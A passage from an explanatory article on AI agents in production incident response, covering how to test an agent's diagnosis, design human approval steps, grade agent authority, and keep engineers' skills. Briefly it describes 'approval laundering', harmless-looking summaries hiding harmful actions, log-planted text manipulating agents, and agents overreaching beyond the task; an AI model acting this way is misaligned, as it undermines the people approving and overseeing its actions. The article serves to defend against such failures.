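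Sometimes the quickest way to test a diagnosis is to apply the mitigation. If the agent blames a release and rollbacks are easy, Palcuie rolls back and checks whether the errors fall. A drop in errors helps users, but it doesn't prove the release caused them. A rollback usually restarts the program too, and the restart alone may have cleared the fault for a while.

### A colleague who has not seen the report, and a commander who knows about it

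A responder can get a useful second opinion by sending a colleague the symptoms, the start time and the effect on users, and asking what he would look at first. She leaves out the agent's diagnosis and her own theory until he has answered. The message takes about a minute to write and perhaps two to five minutes to answer, and she has to wake him if nobody else is on shift. A second opinion makes sense for severe incidents, for actions that are hard to undo, and when the refuting test was inconclusive.

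The step fails if she asks, "The agent says it's the database, do you agree?" In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether they were told it came from an AI or from another person, so presenting the diagnosis as her own idea would not keep it from swaying her colleague. He loses his independence if he first reads the agent's report in the incident channel, so the report should sit behind a link. Two engineers who learned the system from the same people may also share a blind spot. None of the experiments described here tested a second person who had not seen the advice.

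A colleague can help only if someone knows help is needed. In the Go incident Reed retells, responders who knew little Go deployed a fix that an AI had translated from Java, and it caused a second incident. The task had looked small and well defined, but the engineer who wrote the Go service had left long before. The team deployed the service two or three times, and the cleanup took days.

Nobody on the team had the knowledge to catch the error, however carefully they read, and the incident commander did not know to look for that knowledge elsewhere. Reed concludes that anyone who uses AI in an incident should tell the incident commander that they are using it and what for. He also wants AI systems to identify themselves as AI, so that a coordinator knows whether information came from a person.

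Nobody can show that a warning would have prevented the second incident, but the rule requires only one message, which takes about ten seconds. It would be worth adding who can judge the result, for example, "Using AI to port the tagging code to Go. Nobody here reads Go well." The second sentence gives the commander something to act on. Without it, the rule will probably become less useful as AI becomes routine, because "using AI" will be true in every incident and the commander will learn nothing from it.

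### Five minutes on one incident

Suppose a delivery company's order page looks up customers' addresses through an outside map provider. At 02:52, 45% of the lookups begin to time out, and those customers cannot place orders. The agent starts investigating at once. By the time the responder reaches her laptop, a report she has not yet opened concludes that the map provider is too slow and recommends switching to a backup.

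- *Minute 1.* She writes in the incident channel: "First theory: something changed on our side, because the failures started so suddenly." She sends a colleague on the evening shift in another time zone the symptoms and the start time, without a theory, and asks what he would check first.
- *Minute 2.* She opens the report. It cites timeouts on calls to the provider and an outage the provider had last month. The drivers' app uses the same provider, so she writes: "If the provider is slow, the drivers' app should be timing out too. If it isn't, I won't switch."
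- *Minute 3.* She runs the query. The drivers' app has its usual 0.1% of errors, and the provider is answering it in about 190 milliseconds, the same as last week. The diagnosis has failed its test.
- *Minute 4.* Her colleague replies that he would check the order page's own time limit. She opens the list of configuration changes. At 02:50, someone lowered the limit for address lookups from 2 seconds to 0.2 seconds, so any answer that takes slightly longer than usual now counts as a failure.
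- *Minute 5.* She tells the incident commander: "The AI agent blamed the map provider. The drivers' app rules that out. I'm restoring the old time limit." She restores it and watches the error rate.

The agent was right that calls to the provider were timing out. But switching to a backup with similar response times would not have fixed the failures, and she might then have spent another half-hour wondering why both providers were slow. If the drivers' app had also been failing, she would have had much better grounds for switching at minute 3 than the report alone gave her.

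In this incident the first query happened to be decisive. If the evidence is still unclear at minute 5, she should treat the diagnosis as unconfirmed, choose a mitigation she can easily undo, and ask the commander for more people.

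## Deciding which actions need approval, and building the approval step

When the evidence stays unclear, a responder should choose a mitigation that is easy to undo, but at 3 a.m. she may not know which mitigations are reversible. Her team can sort its actions beforehand and have the workflow pause for approval only before those that could do serious damage. At this approval step, nothing further runs until someone accepts or rejects the proposed action.

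### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

Reversibility is whether and how quickly the team can restore the earlier state. Blast radius is how much of a service an action can affect. How soon a mistake shows also matters, because a team can't undo a mistake it hasn't noticed. For example, a change to the retention period for backups takes seconds to reverse, but the team might not notice the error until they need an old backup.

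For a service like the payment example, a first sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | What a mistake can break | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and metrics | Nothing to undo | A heavy query can slow a database, and logs may contain secrets | Minutes, or never for a leaked secret |
| Rolling back a release | Usually, by releasing it again | The servers that receive the old version | Minutes |
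| Restarting a server | No, the contents of its memory are gone | Requests in progress on that server | Seconds, but later for corrupted data |
| Adding servers | Yes | The budget, or a shared database that runs out of connections | Minutes |
| Failover to a standby database | Only with effort, because new payments exist only on the standby | Every payment | Seconds, but hours for missing records |
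| Changing configuration | Usually, if someone recorded the old value | Anything from one server to all customers | Seconds to months |
| Deleting data | Only from a backup | Everything that uses the data | Possibly weeks |

A team should classify each action together with its target and the number of servers it affects, because the same action can be safe in one case and dangerous in another. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) points out that restarting a service that holds data in memory can corrupt work in progress, and that rolling back a healthy copy of a service removes capacity just as demand rises. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) counts an action as low-risk only if it has a well-tested rollback path. It classes permanent configuration edits, broad policy changes and changes to a database's structure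 as high-risk.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that can sort actions this way. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and sends everything else to a person, including actions nobody thought of in advance. For the payment service, the team might forbid the agent from deleting customer data, let it read metrics freely, and have it ask before a failover.

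Some designs test an action before they propose it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for security teams, lets its agent act alone only when a measure is reversible, and makes it write an undo script for every proposal. It first runs the command in a simulated copy of the network, which could reveal, for example, that the agent is about to isolate the only working DNS server. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) treats AI-written repairs as untrusted code and blocks them unless the system's confidence in a successful rollback exceeds a threshold that operators set. A simulated copy seldom carries the real service's full load, so it may miss failures that appear only under load, but it is still a good place to run the undo script once.

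### When a check saves time

Suppose the responder can check a diagnosis before she acts on it. Let *p* be the chance that the diagnosis is right, *c* the minutes the check takes, *d* the share of wrong diagnoses it catches, and *w* the extra minutes she loses by acting on a wrong one. If she never checks, she loses (1 − p) × w minutes on average. If she always checks, she spends c minutes every time and still loses (1 − p) × (1 − d) × w to the errors that slip through. Checking saves time when

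c < (1 − p) × d × w

Meta's Diviner identifies the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations, so p = 0.45. The other inputs are illustrative: a five-minute check that catches 80% of errors, and three possible levels of harm from a wrong action.

| Minutes lost to a wrong action (w) | Average loss without a check | Average loss with a check | The check saves time if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
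| 5 | 2.75 | 5.55 | (never) |
| 25 | 13.75 | 7.75 | 0.75 |
| 240 | 132 | 31.4 | 0.97 |

In the middle row, the check saves six minutes per incident, but it would no longer save time if the agent were right more than 75% of the time. When a wrong action wastes four hours, skipping the check saves time only if the agent is right more than about 97% of the time. A team therefore needs to know w as well as the agent's accuracy to decide which actions need approval.

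The check can also go wrong in the other direction and reject a correct diagnosis. Let *f* be the share of correct diagnoses it rejects and *r* the minutes each rejection wastes. The condition becomes

c + p × f × r < (1 − p) × d × w

If the check rejects one correct diagnosis in ten and each rejection adds 20 minutes, the average loss in the middle row rises from 7.75 to 8.65 minutes, and the point at which checking is no longer worthwhile falls from 0.75 to about 0.68. If it rejects half of the correct diagnoses, the average loss rises to 12.25 minutes and checking loses nearly all of its benefit.

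The appropriate value of p here may be higher than 0.45, because a responder can often choose the right mitigation without knowing the exact mechanism. Diviner pointed in a useful direction in 60% of investigations. At p = 0.6, the five-minute check still saves three minutes on average when a wrong action wastes 25 minutes.

Minutes are also a crude measure, because some do more harm than others. When 8% of payments are failing, about as many fail during a five-minute check as during 24 seconds of total outage. A needless failover that stops all payments for two minutes blocks five times as many. With p = 0.45 and d = 0.8, the check therefore prevents more failed payments than it causes, on average, even though it takes longer than the interruption it prevents. The permanent loss of customers' order records can't be measured in minutes, so deletion needs approval however accurate the agent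 is.

### A rollback that doubles as a test

Palcuie simply rolls back when the agent blames a release and rollbacks are easy, for the reason given in the first row of the table. If the rollback takes two minutes and the error rate responds within another three, a wrong guess wastes five minutes, as long as the check would have taken. The rollback also tests the diagnosis, because if the errors continue, the release is probably not the cause, unless it has left damage behind, such as corrupted records or a long queue.

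A rollback also restarts the server, so if the errors stop, the restart may have helped rather than the older version. In the payment incident, version 7.3 ran on 12 servers. To separate the two effects, the responder could roll back ten of them, restart the eleventh with 7.3 still on it, and take the twelfth out of traffic but otherwise leave it unchanged. The restarted server will work at first because its cache is empty. If its memory then climbs again while memory on the ten rolled-back servers stays flat, the release is at fault.

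One server is left untouched because a rollback destroys evidence. Its memory still contains the objects that filled the cache, so an engineer can inspect them in the morning. Zhao and colleagues point out that every operational action changes the evidence available for later decisions. For the same reason, the responder should not roll back a release and change a setting at the same time, or she won't know which one helped.

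Some rollbacks do harm. If the new release has changed how the database stores payments, the old version may be unable to read the latest ones, or may overwrite them. A rollback can also reopen a security hole that the release closed, or break another service that already relies on the new version. The responder can't check for these problems in two minutes, so the engineers who built the release should mark it as safe or unsafe to roll back before it goes out, and the agent should show that mark beside its recommendation.

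### What an approval step contains

Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, has published a working approval step in *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*. In the example, purchases fail because one server, checkout-worker-07, uses outdated prices from its cache. The workflow gathers the last 30 minutes of failure logs, has an AI agent analyse them, and saves the analysis in the incident's case file. It then waits for approval before clearing the cache on that one server.

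The reviewer answers yes or no and can add notes. If the answer is yes, the workflow carries out the action, runs a query to check whether the failures have stopped, and writes both results to the case file. If the answer is no, it records the decision and does not carry out the action. The published version only simulates clearing the cache, so readers can try both answers safely.

Elastic wants the approval to tie five things together in one record:

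- *Evidence*: the logs and reasoning behind the proposal.
- *Action*: the exact command, target and parameters, and the expected effect.
- *Identity*: who decided, and when.
- *Deadline*: how long the request stays valid.
- *Outcome*: what ran, what the workflow skipped, and whether the service recovered.

The workflow should pause just before the first step that increases the impact on the service. Pausing earlier would delay harmless searches, and pausing later would leave the reviewer approving something that has already happened. Elastic also says an approval request should state what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing, though its own sample form leaves this out.

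A team that copies the sample should change three other details. The evidence query counts only log entries that contain the words "checkout failed: stale pricing cache", so the number on the form can't count against the diagnosis. The query should count all failures by type instead. The query that verifies the fix runs straight after the action but looks back five minutes, so it will still find failures from before the fix. It should run later and count only failures that occurred after the action finished. A sample chat message prints the reviewer's free-text notes after "Approved by", but it should print the name from the reviewer's login.

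The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after widely used open-source software for running services. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) proposes that the record also include the policies in force, the model version, and the hypotheses the agent considered and rejected.

### One exact command, for a limited time

Approval should cover one exact command against named targets. Suppose the responder approves "roll back the payment service to the previous version" at 02:20. At 02:24 a colleague who hasn't seen the request releases version 7.4 with an attempted fix. When the command runs at 02:25, it restores 7.3, the faulty version. "Restart all payment servers that have no free connections" has a similar flaw, because it covers 12 servers when the responder reads it and may cover all 20 when it runs.

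*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. A workflow can guard against this by saving the full command, the list of servers, the version numbers and a digital fingerprint of any script involved. Just before running the command, it compares these with the current state and requests approval again if anything has changed.

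The same paper warns that it may not be possible to judge an action on its own. For example, taking one region out of service may be safe, but taking out a second one ten minutes later could leave too few servers for the traffic. Each approval request should therefore list what the agent has already changed during the incident.

Reviewers sometimes want to answer something other than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One is a simple confirmation, and the other returns control to the person, who can change the parameters or add information. If the reviewer edits a command, the workflow should show her the new version before it runs. A rejection can be ambiguous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they conclude in *Let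 the Agent Do It?* that tools should distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. If the reviewer declines to restart server 7 because she doubts the diagnosis, the agent should not then propose restarting server 8.

Every approval request also needs a deadline, because the evidence behind it goes out of date. The approval step in Elastic's software waits indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. The sample workflow limits the entire run to 30 minutes, so if the agent investigates for 15 minutes, the reviewer has 15 minutes left. Elastic suggests a limit of a few minutes for a traffic shift during an outage and several hours for planned maintenance.

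If no one answers an approval request by the deadline, the action should not run. Elastic tells its readers never to "convert silence into approval", since a responder who doesn't answer may be asleep, busy on another call or still unsure. The outage continues while everyone waits, so the workflow can page a second person halfway through. At the deadline, it should cancel the command, record that the request expired, and collect fresh evidence before anyone asks again. The sample workflow has no step that records an expired request.

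A team may still want some mitigations to go ahead when nobody answers, such as moving up to a fifth of the traffic away from a failing region. It can approve these in advance, in writing, with limits and a named owner. This differs from treating silence as consent because someone has already considered the action and accepted responsibility for it.

### How much authority agents have in practice

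Amazon's Kiro team, which runs the service behind an AI coding product, gives its agent wide access to data but little power to change anything. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that fires at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posts a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It leaves two possible causes open, a software fault or a shortage of capacity, and the engineer types one sentence to choose which to pursue.

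Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. If an investigation takes 200 calls, only about six would change anything, so a team could require a person to approve each one without slowing the investigation much. But the percentage doesn't measure how much damage one write could do, which the Kiro team limits separately. Sessions that run without a person can only read, requests for administrator rights return an error, and credentials expire when the session ends. Only people may close a ticket or change its severity. The agent has begun to draft repairs, and a person must review each one.

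Krafton, the company behind the game PUBG, is stricter and uses AI only to assist its responders. Krafton engineer Junghun Kim says in TechTarget's *Datadog shops* that AI still misjudges incidents, and that the risk is too high when a critical action is hard to roll back. Krafton's average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, so repairs can be fast even when people control every action. The company had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to early June, or about 54 a year. Kim credits the response process his company built over nine years, "not some sort of AI magic", but it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

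Both companies treat what an agent can do and what it may do as separate questions. Zhao and colleagues add a third, namely how well anyone has tested it. They define authority by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Systems, of 22 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analysis | Score or rank data it receives | Interpret the result and act | 0 |
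| L1, copilot | Summarise, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out actions | 14 |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries | Approve conclusions and make all changes | 6 |
| L3, supervised operator | Carry out one approved action | Authorise each action | 0 |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Carry out reversible actions that people approved in advance | Set the limits and review exceptions | 2 |

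Kiro's unattended sessions would count as L2. Elastic's approval step creates an L3 system, and the audit found no L3 systems. Yet in theCUBE's poll on networking, 60% of IT professionals said they take the AI's recommendation and start the automation themselves. Companies are therefore adopting something close to L3 with little published research on how well it works in incidents.

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence on a scale from E0 (an untested idea) to E4 (a controlled comparison of outcomes in production), with benchmarks, replays of past incidents, and real deployments or user studies in between. Neither L4 system has reached E4. Nissist, which carries out steps from troubleshooting guides, was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own changes, but its developers tested it only on benchmarks. In the wider literature, the researchers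 found one system with E4 evidence, Narya, which predicts virtual machine failures and picks from a small set of preventive actions. Its 15-month record in production was possible partly because its actions were so limited.

A better model increases capability but does not change the other two. Zhao and colleagues therefore want a team to withdraw authority when the agent's tools, data or surroundings change materially. The architecture blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a scheme in which every agent starts at the lowest tier, rises slowly and drops at once when something goes wrong. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, so nothing the agent writes can override them. Palcuie adds a condition from self-driving cars, which may cope with sunny California but not with rain in London. An agent that has earned authority on one well-monitored service should have to earn it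 again on the next.

### How approval stops being a check

Approval often fails because people face too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

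The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a responder whose service is down. An incident also produces fewer requests than a long coding session. Anthropic, which sells the tool, ran the study to compare people with an automated filter. The filter blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. We would need measurements from real incidents to know whether a filter could replace the responder's approval, but a filter can already screen requests before the responder sees them.

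Fatigue also builds up over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust in agents that had done well. Habit is the better explanation according to the paper, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

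Cutting the number of requests helps only if people examine those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules on what an agent could always do, never do, or do only after asking. They then saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. In an incident, a team can combine several steps into one request, such as "roll back these ten servers one at a time and stop if errors rise". The request still has to list the exact commands, because a summary like this only describes what the agent intends to do.

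Other requests fail because the approver can't tell what the command will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases users had switched approval requests off, and in 31 the request told them too little; some cases involved both. Approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" permits whatever the script contains. The responder needs to see the command's effect, such as "restarts 12 of 20 payment servers, all at once".

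A readable summary can still mislead, because the agent that made the diagnosis usually writes it too. If the agent has mistaken a lost cache for a surge in traffic, its summary will describe a surge. Attackers can also exploit this. The Singapore Consensus mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks where a harmless-looking summary conceals a harmful action. Zhao and colleagues warn that text planted in a log can manipulate the agent that reads it.

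A study of AI-drafted literature reviews, which involve much less time pressure than incident response, suggests that forcing people to stop does not ensure that they check. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that drafts these reviews and makes the user confirm its work at three points. After about 15 minutes of use, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in its output without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5, although the design kept reminding them to verify. Another 19 chose 1 or 2. Most participants were students or researchers, and they reported an attitude, so the study doesn't show how many would have skipped a check.

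Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should therefore write the most important parts of the request. It can take the command and the targets from the instruction it is about to run, and the current readings from the monitoring system. For the mistaken failover in the payment incident, the software would write: "Switches all 20 servers to the standby database. Interrupts every payment for about two minutes. The current database is using 35% of its processing power." The agent's argument that the database is overloaded can follow.

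## Keeping engineers able to disagree with the machine

A responder who knows how the database behaves when it is overloaded will doubt the agent's diagnosis when she reads "The current database is using 35% of its processing power." A responder without that knowledge can't tell whether 35% is low, so she may approve the failover even though she has read the evidence against it.

This knowledge determines *d*, the share of wrong diagnoses that a check catches. In the earlier example, where a wrong action wastes 25 minutes, the five-minute check saved an average of six minutes per incident because it caught 80% of the errors. If the engineer catches only 20%, the same check makes the average incident about two minutes longer. The check breaks even when the engineer catches about 36% of errors, but the approval record doesn't show whether the engineer is above or below that rate.

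### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating a process plant or a cockpit can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who is supposed to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may therefore have lost the skill to take over. He also needs more skill than normal at that point, because something is usually wrong with the plant.

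Operators also learn a process by trying things and seeing whether they work, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Teams that adopt AI agents today are in a similar position, because their senior engineers learned to debug without them.

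She also described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over lacks that understanding and must decide with very little information. A responder who wakes to a finished diagnosis is in the same position.

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her research on situational awareness, applied the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). As Reed summarises her, people pay less attention as an AI becomes more capable. She also argues that AI copes poorly with situations unlike those it learned from, and incidents are often of that kind. That point is weaker now, because agents can sometimes work through a failure nobody has seen before, as Claude did with the New Year's Eve fraud.

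Automation tends to leave people the unusual and ambiguous problems, which InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* calls the "leftover principle". If six engineers shared 54 incidents a year, roughly Krafton's recent rate, each would handle nine. If an agent resolved 90% of those incidents alone, each engineer would handle about one a year, and it would be one the agent had failed to resolve.

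### What a responder learns from approving a fix

Palcuie asks what he would have learned if Claude had found the error and suggested a rollback, and he had approved it and it had worked. He says he has not resolved the question. He thinks senior responders differ from others because they have suffered through earlier outages and watched colleagues debug, not because they are smarter.

One of Palcuie's own success stories illustrates the problem. Some of Anthropic's servers were crashing, and he was reading the logs by hand. A colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training yet pointed Claude at the same logs. Claude found the file and line number of the failure before Palcuie had finished two pages. That helped with the incident, but the colleague had not needed to learn to read the logs. Palcuie had spent his own first three months there as the only person on call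 for the system that serves Claude, which he calls a stressful but fast way to learn it.

Palcuie worries about senior engineers' incentives. Companies keep on-call teams small partly so that the people who get paged will spend their other working hours fixing the causes. If an agent restarts the payment servers every time their cache fills, nobody gets woken up and the leak may remain for months. Palcuie also hopes that agents will free engineers to prevent whole classes of incidents, but the same tool could weaken their incentive to do so. A team can give them another reason by assigning an owner to any fault the agent has fixed, say, three times.

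When an agent handles the easy incidents, junior engineers lose practice at finding the right rollback command with people waiting, so they may misjudge how to respond to a large failure that the agent can't resolve. Great Circle argues that the loss starts before any incident, because engineers learn what a healthy system looks like from routine deployments, tuning and troubleshooting. If AI does that work, a responder may know too little about the system even in an incident where nobody uses AI.

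### Whether doctors lost skill after using AI

The most direct measurements of people's skill after working with AI come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

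Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

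Nobody assigned examinations to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The review also mentions seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

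| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors performed no better or worse afterwards than at the start. Ordinary learning during the study could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

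For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they had used AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A drop as large as the one in the Polish estimate, where the ratio was 0.69, is unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The two studies make skill loss in responders plausible but do not show that it is inevitable. They also tested a different kind of skill. A colonoscopist repeats one visual search many times a month, while a responder handles fewer incidents and has to reason about a different fault each time. Because responders get less practice to begin with, they might lose more skill by giving some of that practice up, but nobody has measured this.

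### Developers who learned a library with AI

Engineers also have to learn systems they have never worked with, because production software keeps changing. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects this kind of learning. The study randomly divided 52 developers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. One group had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Without AI, both groups then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and debugging.

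The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference in scores was statistically significant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The score gap was widest on the debugging questions, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

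Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code scored 24% on average and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and resolved their own errors scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions.

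Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so senior responders may also learn less about a new service if an agent does the first months of debugging. The experiment doesn't show that people lose skills they already have. Because the quiz came straight after the task, the experiment also can't show whether the gap would last. The assistant used GPT-4o, a much older model than those used by today's agents.

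Two other studies, with weaker designs, suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, but they had chosen when to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found slower skill growth among those whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI. The pattern did not hold for users linked to elite contests.

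According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because companies record what people produce with AI and not what they learn. Average repair time also measures output and not learning, so it can fall because the agent is fast, even while the engineers become less able to work without it.

### Working some incidents by hand

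The people who recommend the remedies below report no trials of them with on-call engineers. They base each recommendation on other fields or on experience.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. An on-call team can reserve some low-severity incidents for this, during working hours:

1. The agent investigates as usual, but its report stays closed.
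2. The responder works until she can name a cause and the evidence for it, or until 20 minutes have passed.
3. She opens the report and notes what she missed and what the agent missed.
4. If the incident gets worse at any point, she opens the report at once.

Diagnosing by hand takes longer. If Diviner accounted for the whole 52% reduction at Meta, a half-hour incident would take just over an hour without it. The 20-minute limit prevents most of this delay in a real outage, and the team should exclude any incident in which customers are losing money or data.

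Engineers can practice with less at stake during routine work, because nothing is broken. Great Circle suggests deploying manually when risk is low. A junior engineer who releases the payment service by hand once a month will know where its versions are listed and how long a rollback takes.

### Drills with a wrong diagnosis

A responder can also practise rejecting a diagnosis in a drill. The organiser breaks a test copy of the service, or replays the data from an old incident, and writes a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the agent's usual format. For the payment release with the growing cache, the organiser would name the database as the cause and cite real graphs. The responder accepts or rejects the diagnosis and says which observation was decisive. Afterwards the group discusses what would have exposed the error sooner.

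Some of the machine's diagnoses in a drill should be right, or engineers will learn to reject them all. The organiser should tell engineers beforehand that a diagnosis may be wrong, and should never plant errors in a real incident. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

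Some drills can be simple. Operators could learn from simple pictures to recognise faults that show up on a steady display, but they needed a changing simulation to learn faults that appear only over time. Screenshots would therefore be enough for a drill on a wrong configuration value, while a drill on a memory leak needs moving graphs. Trainers can't simulate unknown faults, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. One such strategy for responders is to compare failing servers with healthy ones.

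Great Circle proposes a different exercise, in which the team has to investigate a production problem while the AI tools are down. This can reveal gaps that a wrong diagnosis would not, such as an engineer having forgotten the query language because the agent has written every query for a year.

Aviation offers a guide to how often to run drills. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) cites the US rule that airline captains must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, covering failures such as losing an engine during take-off. Many pilots never experience an engine failure outside a simulator, but those who do have little time to respond. The crew of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning, although it could have flown on its other engine. The accident shows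 how quickly a wrong diagnosis can do harm, but not that more drills would have saved the flight.

Two two-hour drills a year would take six engineers 24 working hours in total, plus preparation. At an illustrative $100 an hour, those 24 hours would cost $2,400, about as much as a company that loses $50,000 per hour of downtime would lose in three minutes. It isn't known whether two drills a year are enough for engineers. Kalache works for Rootly, which has helped build an incident simulator, so he has a commercial reason to recommend drills.

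### Explaining the fix and writing the review

Before a junior responder approves a fix, she can explain it to a senior colleague or the incident commander without reading from the agent's report. She says what failed, how the proposed action will stop the harm, and what could go wrong. She might say, "Version 7.3 never empties its cache, so the servers run out of memory. Rolling back restores the old cache code. It could fail if the old version can't read the new payment records." This takes a minute or two. If she can't explain the fix, the senior colleague decides whether to approve it, and they go through the incident together the next day.

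The closest evidence for this step comes from only two developers, who questioned the AI's code until they understood it. Kalache doubts that engineers learn much when an agent explains its own work to them, and compares it to watching tennis instead of playing. The responder should therefore explain the agent's work herself.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, so a display that is very easy to take in may teach them little. A clear AI report could have the same drawback. Making reports harder to read during an outage would be a mistake, but once service is restored, the team can work out for themselves what the information means.

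Postmortems are a natural place for engineers to build the knowledge they need to disagree with the machine. Palcuie used to have less experienced engineers write up incidents they had taken part in, so that they would learn how the parts of the system fit together. The write-ups were a chore, and Claude now writes the first draft, which he finds about 80% right but weak on causes.

Reed objects more strongly to AI-written reviews. He argues that an AI summarises what is in the record, while a review is meant to find what nobody saw or wrote down. He knows of an incident that happened because somebody came back from holiday, a cause he would not expect an AI to discover. He would rather a team stopped doing reviews than filed only AI summaries, since nobody will read the summaries.

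The two positions are compatible with dividing the work. The agent can assemble the timeline, which is tedious to do and easy to check. A person who worked on the incident can then interview the others and write the rest, including what each of them believed at the time and what changed their minds. If the agent's diagnosis was wrong, the review should record who noticed and how, because the next responder can learn more from that than from the corrected cause. Neither Palcuie nor Reed says how many hours this takes.

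### If agents keep improving

An engineer might object that all this preserves skills nobody will need. Reed himself points out that hardly anyone writes assembly code now that compilers produce it. Great Circle grants that earlier automation, such as autoscaling, was usually worth the loss of knowledge that came with it. Palcuie expects models to keep getting better, so a team could spend years practising work that agents will soon do more reliably.

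The objection is right about some skills. Engineers don't need to remember the exact syntax of a query or command if they can look it up, and Shen and Tamkin expect low-level code writing to matter less. Knowing which services depend on each other, or what the database looks like on a normal night, is harder to look up in the middle of an outage.

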